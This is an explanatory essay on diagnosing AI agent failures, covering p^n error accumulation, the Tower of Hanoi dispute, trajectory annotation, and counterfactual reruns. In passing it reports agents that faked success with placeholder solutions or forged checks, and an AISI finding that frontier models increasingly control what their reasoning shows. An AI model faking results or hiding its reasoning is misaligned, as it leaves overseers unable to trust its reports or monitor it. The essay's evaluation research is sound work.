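An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step (p) can do every step of the 1,000-step task, yet it would almost certainly fail 100 attempts in a row, so repeating the run would make it look incapable. A better check is to test the agent on shorter stretches of the same task. If it completes 20 steps about 82% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time, as p^n predicts, its failures on the full task probably come from occasional slips over many steps.

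Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With the chance of finishing the whole task (s) set at 50%, an agent can manage about 69 steps if its chance of getting each step right (p) is 99%, and about 693 if p is 99.9%. That improvement of 0.9 percentage points would be barely visible on a short test, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

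Ord applies the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula also predicts that the length an agent can complete 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which gives a prediction of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that agents are bad at recovering from a mistake in any of them.

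### Is the failure rate constant?

Across METR's models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant failure rate predicts a ratio of about three. Success therefore falls sooner than Ord's formula predicts, and then more slowly. Zhao quotes Ord's revised view from 2026, that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". (A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far.)

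Zhao argues that this kind of curve can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 100 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each group, but the rate inferred from the combined curve falls from 3.8% per minute at the start to 0.8% at one hour, because by then almost all the successes are on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

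Experiments that vary the length of one task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model and task this way. In 28 of them, p^n fit the decline in success better than a straight line or a threshold. In the rest, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. So p^n is a good first guess, but an evaluator shouldn't assume it holds.

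Sinha and colleagues examined how p changes during a task. To isolate execution, they gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

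Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse these models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because one early slip can cause many later ones, a run full of errors isn't necessarily stronger evidence of inability than a run with one. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

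Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, that would be about one error per 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one per 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't mistake execution failures for an inability to reason. I would add that staying accurate over thousands of steps is also an ability, and larger models are better at it. So a failure to execute a known plan may be no easier to avoid than a failure to find one.

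Steps can also be harder because they are part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists that the model had to consult seem to explain the largest part of the drop. Success on a short version may therefore overstate how well an agent handles the same steps in the full task.

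### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. Much of the dispute over their paper concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

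The models had to write out every move without tools. They did well with few disks and began to fail at seven or eight, and their success rate eventually fell to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers considered this especially significant, because following a procedure should be easier than inventing one.

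Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. The clearest problem was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked them as failures.

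Lawsen also blamed output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, while 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, which show that the models could produce the algorithm but not that they could have carried out the moves themselves.

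The output limit can't explain failures at eight disks, because a solution of that size needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen, who corrected several errors in the comment's first version, accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In another person's test, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because models still failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. They also reported that the first wrong move in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi came at around move 40. A model that stops early to save space wouldn't make an illegal move at that point, so this is good evidence against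 Lawsen's explanation.

But we would also expect an early mistake under p^n. If the first error comes at move 40 on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and the chance of completing all 255 moves is below 0.2%. With a constant error rate, the number of disks shouldn't affect when the first mistake comes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and got past move 100 with 10. This looks more like Zhao's finding that the same early steps go worse in a longer task.

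Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit no longer mattered. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the critics were right about River Crossing and mostly wrong about output limits, and the number of moves did not predict difficulty well.

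### Accumulated slips or hard steps

The sudden drop in accuracy made it look as if the models had stopped being able to reason. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation. They found that p^n fits long, repetitive tasks badly, and propose that small errors in a model's attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens matter) add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable parameters. In its simplest case, the accuracy on a task of length c is

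a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r is the level of noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A p^n curve that also passes through 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The new curve stays high for longer and then drops faster, although nothing about the model's method has changed.

The formula fitted nearly all the results from eight tasks and three models. On one task, the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied, the models showed the same collapse the Apple team had found. Because the formula has two adjustable parameters, a good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, but it does show that a sudden collapse isn't enough to establish a failure of reasoning.

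If slips cause the failures, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system handles each step separately, calling the model repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the votes are independent, requiring a lead of three reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million.

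Voting fails on steps that the model usually gets wrong. If each vote is right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes all agree, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes about 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten less than 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. In larger versions of the puzzle, o4-mini's error rate was almost zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. In the Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 disks, it was at most 8% on every step.

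These hard steps mostly differed between models, so they reflect the models more than the puzzle. Having the model work out eight moves ahead often fixed them. This extended o4-mini's range from 11 pieces per side to 13, or from 143 moves to 195. An evaluator can therefore use the position of errors as a clue. Scattered errors suggest slips, while repeated errors at the same step suggest that the model lacks something it needs there.

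Models have improved on these puzzles, but the published tests don't include the newest ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses across nine puzzles, but it used 2025 models such as Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newest model in any of these puzzle studies is GPT-5.2, which solved a 323-move version of Checkers Jumping in 80% of runs at low reasoning effort with Pushkin and Abbé's look-ahead method. Eight disks may therefore not be the limit for today's best models. The limit also matters little for an agent that can run code, since even mid-2025 models could write a short program to produce the moves.

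## Reading the run: how to annotate a failed trajectory

Difficulty estimates and repeated runs can suggest that a failure was avoidable, but someone has to read the trajectory to find out what went wrong. One person's impression is weak evidence, because a long run usually contains many odd-looking steps, most of them harmless. Researchers therefore annotate trajectories by labelling runs or single steps according to written rules, so that other people can check whether they would have chosen the same labels.

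### Choosing a question and a sample

"Did the agent lack the ability?" is too broad a question to answer from one trajectory. Dubois and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading some runs, and then narrowing it to something that leaves visible signs. For example, an annotator can usually tell whether the agent already had the information it needed when it went wrong. If the agent had the right figure on screen and copied the one below it, it probably slipped, whereas an agent that never worked out where to look may have lacked the ability.

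Evaluators can rarely read every run. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking runs from tasks with mixed results, runs that stopped close to a limit, and cases where a model failed an easy task but solved harder ones. Such a sample probably contains more slips than usual, which makes them easier to find, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

The sample should include successes, because they give the annotator something to compare with. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lines up a successful and a failed run of web agents on the same task, finds the last state that both runs reached, and compares what each agent did next. Sometimes the failing agent took a different action, and sometimes it gave its answer too early or carried on when it should have answered. Including successes also protects against bias, because an annotator who knows that every run failed will tend to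 find a fatal mistake in each one.

To cover more runs, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some. This works for spotting a broken set-up but not for finding mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

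### Writing the codebook

A codebook lists the labels and defines each one, with examples that fit and examples that don't. It should also have an "other" label for failures that the listed labels don't cover.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built their failure categories from the data. They described each failure in a few plain words and merged similar descriptions into categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. Then they froze the categories and relabelled the earlier runs. Categories built this way may suit only the runs they came from. Rahman and colleagues instead fixed 88 categories before classifying any mistakes, and ten of those categories never occurred. Because a list fixed in advance may also miss something, they wrote free-form descriptions of the mistakes that fit no category, which is how they discovered agents that faked success with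 placeholder solutions or forged checks.

Annotators should record what the agent did wrong and how much it mattered in separate fields. *AgentAtlas* (2026) criticises the AgentRx categories for merging the two, since the same kind of mistake can be harmless in one run and fatal in another. To separate slips from inability, evaluators also need a field for whether the agent did the same kind of thing correctly elsewhere. For example, an agent that converts nine dates correctly and gets the tenth wrong can probably convert dates.

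### Two annotators and a measure of agreement

At least two people should then label the same runs without seeing each other's labels. Dubois and colleagues add that the labelers shouldn't know what result the researcher expects and should see the runs in random order. A third person can settle disagreements.

Even two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

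κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two annotators each call 70% of failures slips and the rest inability, and they agree on 80% of runs. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so κ is only 0.52.

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether 158 failures came from the agent or from a defect in the task, and reached a κ above 0.84. A version of the paper that covers one software benchmark reports 0.929. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step came first. The team discarded the few runs that a third annotator couldn't settle, so the published labels are somewhat cleaner than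 labels for ordinary runs would be. Judgments about how agents work together can be much harder. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether cooperating agents had properly grounded their information, and reached only 0.398 on a version of κ for larger groups. Barke and colleagues give no agreement figure in their main text, so it is hard to tell how much their labels depend on who did the labelling.

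None of these figures measures agreement on whether the agent lacked the ability or made an avoidable mistake. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the labels right, because two annotators can share a mistaken assumption.

### Scaling up with a model

Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, or 42.7 hours for 115 runs. For thousands of runs, evaluators use a language model as a judge and check its labels against human labels on a sample. The sample must not include runs used to write the judge's instructions. It should include runs in which the judge found no mistakes, so that people can catch any it missed.

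Dubois and colleagues recommend a prompt that asks the judge for an explanation before the label and for the exact lines that support it, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Judges also sometimes carry on with the agent's task instead of grading the run. A new judge model needs a new check, even if the instructions stay the same.

The human labels also make it possible to correct the judge's totals. Say they show that a judge catches 80% of slips and wrongly labels 10% of other failures as slips. If it calls 20% of 1,000 new failures slips, the true share x satisfies

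0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.2,

so x is about 14%. This works only if the new runs resemble the ones that people labelled.

### Three definitions of the decisive error

Many studies ask annotators to find the decisive error, the step that caused the failure, but its definition varies between studies. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

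Barke and colleagues look for the first unrecoverable failure, meaning the earliest one from which the agent didn't recover. Their annotators mark every failure in the run, then work backwards from the end to find it.

Rahman and colleagues call a step an error only if the agent committed to a decision instead of just reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. The run's first mistake is the earliest such step.

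These definitions can pick three different steps in one short run. In this invented example, an agent has to report how much an office spent on travel in March, including tax.

1. The agent lists a folder and sees two files, march.csv and march_old.csv.
2. It opens march.csv, which turns out to be empty. (The other file contains the right total.)
3. It finds the individual payments in the expenses database.
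4. It adds up the column named "amount" and gets £8,000. Nothing so far indicates that this column leaves out tax.
5. It opens the database's help page, which explains that "amount" excludes tax, and decides to keep its total.
6. It submits £8,000. The right answer is £9,600.

The Who&When definition picks step 2, because the agent would have succeeded if it had opened the other file. Barke and colleagues' procedure picks step 4, because the agent recovered from the empty file but not from adding up the wrong column. Rahman and colleagues' definition picks step 5, because the agent's earlier choices were reasonable at the time and it went wrong only when it kept a total that the help page contradicted.

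Even these answers depend on how strictly we read the definitions. If opening march.csv doesn't count as wrong, Who&When's decisive error moves to step 4. If "unrecoverable" means that recovery was impossible, not just that it didn't happen, the error under Barke and colleagues' definition moves to step 6, because the agent could have corrected its total at any time before submitting.

Step 5 is the most useful of these for judging ability, because the agent had the information and didn't use it. The failures at steps 2 and 4 were mostly bad luck and reveal little about the agent. The Who&When definition is better for deciding what to change in a rerun, because it is based on which correction would have worked.

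### Hindsight and recovered errors

An annotator who knows how a run ended will judge its earlier decisions to be worse than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who has seen that the right answer is £9,600 will be tempted to blame the agent for step 4. Barke and colleagues' procedure is prone to this bias because it starts from the final failure. Annotators can guard against it by judging each step before they read the next. They can then reread the run with the answer key, which may reveal errors that nobody could have spotted from the trajectory alone.

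A weakness of judging agents only by the evidence available is that they are partly responsible for what evidence they have. A careful agent might have checked whether "amount" included tax before adding it up. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) allows for this by counting omissions. Its reviewers look for the earliest "action, omission, or unsupported belief" that materially reduces the chance of finishing within the remaining budget, and they don't count harmless exploration. By that definition, step 4 might be the error after all.

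Annotators can also blame a failure on an error that the agent recovered from. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run that was labeled as failing because an agent failed to open some documents in a web browser. But the system got past that problem by switching to a tool for reading files. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving a made-up file path.

*Aegis* (2025) leaves out errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome. This keeps the labels simple but loses useful evidence, because an agent that corrects an error has shown that it can do that step. Barke and colleagues keep this evidence by recording every error and then marking the decisive one. This takes more work, as they found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks.

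Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs where they made at least one mistake. Recovery seemed to depend on the feedback they got. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but succeeded only 19% of the time. The researchers treat these comparisons as preliminary. If they hold up, the same mistake may cause failure in one environment but not in another, so a failed run isn't evidence of a worse mistake.

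One error also tends to cause others, as in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Annotators should therefore label each error as new or as following from an earlier one.

### Do the categories separate inability from slips?

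A run described in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why category labels often don't settle whether a task was too hard or the agent made an avoidable mistake. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved the right table, but another left out the tenth film, Demon Slayer, and included the film just below it, so the final count was five instead of six. Most annotators would call this a reasoning error or a misread tool output. An agent that can't reliably read long tables would produce the same trajectory as one that slipped once, so being off by only one film doesn't show that the error was a slip.

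MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, has 14 failure modes. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they built it from 150 runs of multi-agent systems, with agreement between annotators of κ = 0.88, and sorted the modes into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agent, the most common modes were repeating a step (15.7%), acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%) and ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%).

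These modes describe what the agent did, and any of them could come from a slip or from inability. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the MAST paper's view that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because some failures come from how the system is organised. This suggests looking at the scaffold before blaming the model, but it doesn't establish the cause of any particular failure.

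AgentRx has nine categories and is better at separating faults that may not be the agent's. Four of the categories cover underspecified requests, requests that no available tool can fulfil, blocks by safety policies or access restrictions, and system failures. Together they account for 38 of the 115 runs, or a third, though some of these may still be partly the agent's fault, for example if it could have asked the user for the missing detail. The largest category, misinterpreting a tool's output, accounts for another 36 runs and has the same ambiguity as the film example.

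In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models. They divide failures into problems with planning and acting, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome, and link each type to skills such as self-correction or keeping track of the current state. This comes closest to a theory of ability, but it assumes that failures come from missing skills. If every monitoring failure counts as evidence of poor monitoring skill, none can be a slip. They also report that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, which is better evidence of a missing skill than any single label.

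*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has the most promising categories for this purpose: missing knowledge, a wrong approach, flawed execution of a sound approach, and infrastructure problems. Flawed execution sounds like a slip, but the category would also include an agent that writes buggy code every time. The test for missing knowledge is weaker, because it is whether an expert in the field would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would avoid most slips too.

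A label therefore works best as a hypothesis to test on other runs. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) take an explanation of one failure and build "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If there are at least three siblings and the agent makes the same error in two thirds or more of them, they attribute the failure to the agent's general behaviour. If the error never recurs, they treat it as specific to the task. Human checkers accepted 90.0% of the resulting descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives. The descriptions seem quite accurate, but a recurring error may still be a habit that one line of instructions would fix.

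### How well models find the decisive error

In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the Who&When runs but the exact step in only 14.2%. The consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slightly wrong tool argument that sets off a series of error messages and retries. A judge that rates each step separately will probably mark the last retry as the mistake.

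Newer methods try to trace errors to their source. Barke and colleagues' system turns the tools' specifications and the task's rules into checks, runs them on every step, and gives the violations to a judge. For example, it recounts the T-shirts in a product listing and compares the result with the number the agent reported. This raised step accuracy from 32.2% to 54.0% on customer-service runs. Accuracy reached 83.3% on incident-response runs, but the typical run had only three steps and a plain judge already reached 80.9%. On the much longer Magentic-One runs, accuracy stayed at 31.8%, no better than with the plain judge.

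In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first have a model predict how the task should be solved, without seeing the intermediate steps. The system then traces which steps depend on which and checks whether correcting a suspect step would have made the run succeed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use the internal states of a small open model to score each step, then pass evidence from later steps back to the earlier ones they depend on. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested newer commercial models with ordinary prompts.

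The table gives each study's best step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. Runs by automatically generated teams average 9 steps, and runs by hand-built teams average 29.

| Study | Method | Generated teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues | Tracing dependencies | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Internal states of a small model | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ordinary prompts, newer models | 52.4% | 39.3% |

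Zheng and colleagues found that newer models with ordinary prompts did at least as well as the elaborate methods, which counts against Rafi and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models alone won't solve the problem. But the samples are small. The 39.3% appears to be 11 of 28 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 58%.

Deng and colleagues report 52.7% on both parts of Who&When combined and 80.3% on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted the errors. Most of that difference comes from the runs rather than the method, since the same model, when simply asked for the decisive step, scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Pro. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, and it is certainly easier to agree on where they are.

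Natural errors in long runs are still hard to find. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best software score to 48.7%, so a human reader can often use a judge's answer to decide roughly where to start. Scout, a much smaller model the researchers trained on human labels, located mistakes better than the large judges.

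The judges were also unreliable at detecting whether a run had failed at all. When GPT-5.5 flagged a software run as failed, it was right 60.9% of the time, not much better than the 51% it would have scored by flagging every run. Claude Opus 4.6 instead missed about two thirds of the failures. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so current judges may do better.

Automated judges are more reliable with broad labels than with fine ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an automated judge that could run code and inspect files reached a κ of 0.83 on whether the agent or the task was at fault, about 90% of the agreement between people. Rahman and colleagues compared two model judges and found that the judges agreed fairly well on the broad family of a mistake (κ of 0.66) but poorly on its exact category (0.30). *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise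 found that models often identified broad categories from a whole transcript but had trouble with specific ones.

Judges' errors don't always reflect a lack of ability either. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of small open models, and it identified the decisive step far more often than the models did in their own answers. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the generated teams rose from 14.3% with the best prompt to 47.6% with the classifier. The researchers conclude that models have knowledge their answers don't express. That may be partly right, but the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may also have learned the annotators' habits.

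### Is there one decisive error?

The main objection to this line of work is that a failed run may not have one decisive step. In the travel example, the agent would have succeeded if it had opened the other file, checked the column or heeded the help page. Any one of these corrections would have been enough, so calling one mistake the cause is partly a convention.

Disagreement between annotators supports the objection. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When and chose the same step as the original annotators in only 16 of them, or 36%. Some of the disagreement comes from the different definitions, and some probably comes from mistakes. A judge that perfectly reproduced one set of labels would therefore score 36% against the other. The best model in the table scored 39.3% on hand-built agent teams, which include these runs. Low scores there may be due to disputed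 labels as much as to weak judges.

Researchers differ in how they handle runs with more than one decisive step. *AgenTracer* (2025) allows a run to have several and selects one of them, which at least makes the convention explicit. Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs. Rafi and colleagues define the decisive error as the smallest set of steps whose correction would bring success. This definition covers runs where two errors each cause failure, so correcting only one wouldn't help. But if correcting either of two steps would be enough, each step is a smallest set, and the researchers again choose the earliest.

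Rahman and colleagues found that trained annotators can apply one definition fairly consistently (κ = 0.73). But consistent labels can still reflect a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach simplifies failures with several causes. They also report that about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point because the failure builds up gradually. An annotation form needs an option for such runs, or annotators will have to invent a decisive step.

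The objection is a bigger problem for leaderboards that rank judges than for the diagnosis of a single failure. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent could have done better can list every plausible error and examine each one. But any claim that a correction would have saved the run is a guess until someone makes the correction and replays the run.

### When the reasoning isn't visible

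Annotators may learn less from a model's reasoning in future. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

Rahman and colleagues judged whether agents noticed their first mistake by reading what they wrote afterwards, and found no sign that they had noticed in 38.5% of cases. They call this a lower bound on how often agents are unaware of their errors. But an agent that notices an error without mentioning it would count as unaware, which would make the figure too high.

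When an agent's reasoning is hidden, annotators can still see from its tool calls and their outputs what it did and what information it had, but they lose much of the evidence about why. In the travel example, they would see the agent open the help page and then submit £8,000. The agent might have overlooked the sentence about tax, which would be a slip, or read it without understanding that it changed the answer. An evaluator could learn more by moving that sentence to the top of the help page and running the agent again.

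## Fixing the suspected cause and running again

A label on a failed run is a hypothesis about why it failed. To test it, an evaluator changes the suspected cause, keeps everything else the same and lets the agent continue.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that blaming a failure on something earlier in the run requires evidence from fixing the suspected cause and running the agent again. Someone who only reads the transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. Few researchers run this test. When two AI coders classified 41 papers on agent failures, one found one paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

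Even careful labels can be wrong. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 runs from the Who&When benchmark. In seven, they found no clear error at the step the original annotators had marked as decisive.

### Comparing with unaltered reruns

A corrected run that succeeds proves little by itself, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Suppose an evaluator corrects a suspect step, continues the run from there ten times, and sees six successes. The evaluator then restores the run to the same point, keeps the agent's original action, continues ten more times, and sees three successes.

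Doubling the success rate sounds impressive, but the evidence is weak. If the correction did nothing, the nine successes fell between the two groups by luck. The chance that at least six of them landed in the corrected group is

[C(10,6)·C(10,3) + C(10,7)·C(10,2) + C(10,8)·C(10,1) + C(10,9)·C(10,0)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 = 18.5%.

Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to 37%. The estimated benefit of the correction is 30 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +60. An evaluator who started with no opinion should still think it roughly 90% likely that the correction helps at least a little. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator would need about 42 runs of each kind.

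Fewer runs are enough when the agent almost always fails without the fix. If the fix had no effect, a difference as large as six successes in ten runs with it and none in ten without it would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

An unaltered rerun can either keep the agent's original action at the suspect step or restart just before that step and let the agent choose again. Keeping the action shows how often the agent recovers from it. This is the right comparison for a correction, because the corrected and unaltered runs then differ only in that action. Letting the agent choose again shows how often it makes the mistake. If it usually chooses correctly, the original mistake was probably a slip.

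### Correcting one step

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turns this comparison into a benchmark. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. The researchers kept 62 persistent failures. In each case, the agent had failed the task in at least two of three attempts, and when the researchers replayed its own action from an early point, it succeeded at most one time in five.

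A second model then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the state just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times after its original action, and scored the correction by the difference in success rates.

With corrections from Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, 51.3 points more than with the original actions (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. For 57 of the 62 failures, at least one model's correction led to at least one success. Changing a single action was often enough for the agent to succeed, but an evaluator who had only repeated these runs would have concluded that the agents probably couldn't do the tasks.

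A successful correction shows that the agent could do the rest of the task, but not that it could have taken the corrected step itself, because another model supplied that step. A correction halfway through a long run is a much better test of the agent than one at the end. When models chose to correct the final step, 90% of the continuations succeeded, but the agent had almost nothing left to do.

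In one of the 62 failures, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the grader rejected the run because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed quite different corrections:

| Correction | Models | Successes after it | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email (step 43) | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order (step 34) | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
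| Look up a different order (step 34) | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund (step 42) | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Rewriting the email and looking up an order nine steps earlier both seem to have helped, which supports the objection that a failed run may not have a single decisive error. The changed refund apparently made things worse, but without the unaltered runs it would have seemed to have no effect. The last column also varies from step to step, so an evaluator should compare each correction with unaltered runs from the same step. With only five runs in each cell, some of these differences are surely due to chance. The average over 62 failures is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

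The diagnoses vary too. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and the benefit of its correction for a given failure changed by an average of 21 points. One unsuccessful correction therefore doesn't show that a failure was unavoidable, because a second diagnosis might have led to a better correction.

With some methods, a lucky rerun can easily make the wrong step look responsible for a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. If unaltered runs succeed 30% of the time and the evaluator tries five useless replacements, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An evaluator who applied this rule to every step of a long run would therefore count most of the steps as responsible.

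*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead measures how far changing one step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes. When several steps interact, it divides the credit using Shapley values, which average what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. In a synthetic test, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two interacting steps and, correctly, about zero to an irrelevant third step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the tests covered only two synthetic models, so it is still unclear how well the method works on real agents.

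### Restarting from an earlier state

Restarting a run many times from several points shows where the agent's chance of success dropped. In an invented example, restarts from before step 5 succeed 70% of the time, and restarts from just after it succeed 10% of the time. The agent must usually get step 5 right, so its original choice there was probably a slip. If restarts from before step 5 also succeeded only 10% of the time, the agent would either be repeating the mistake or failing for some other reason.

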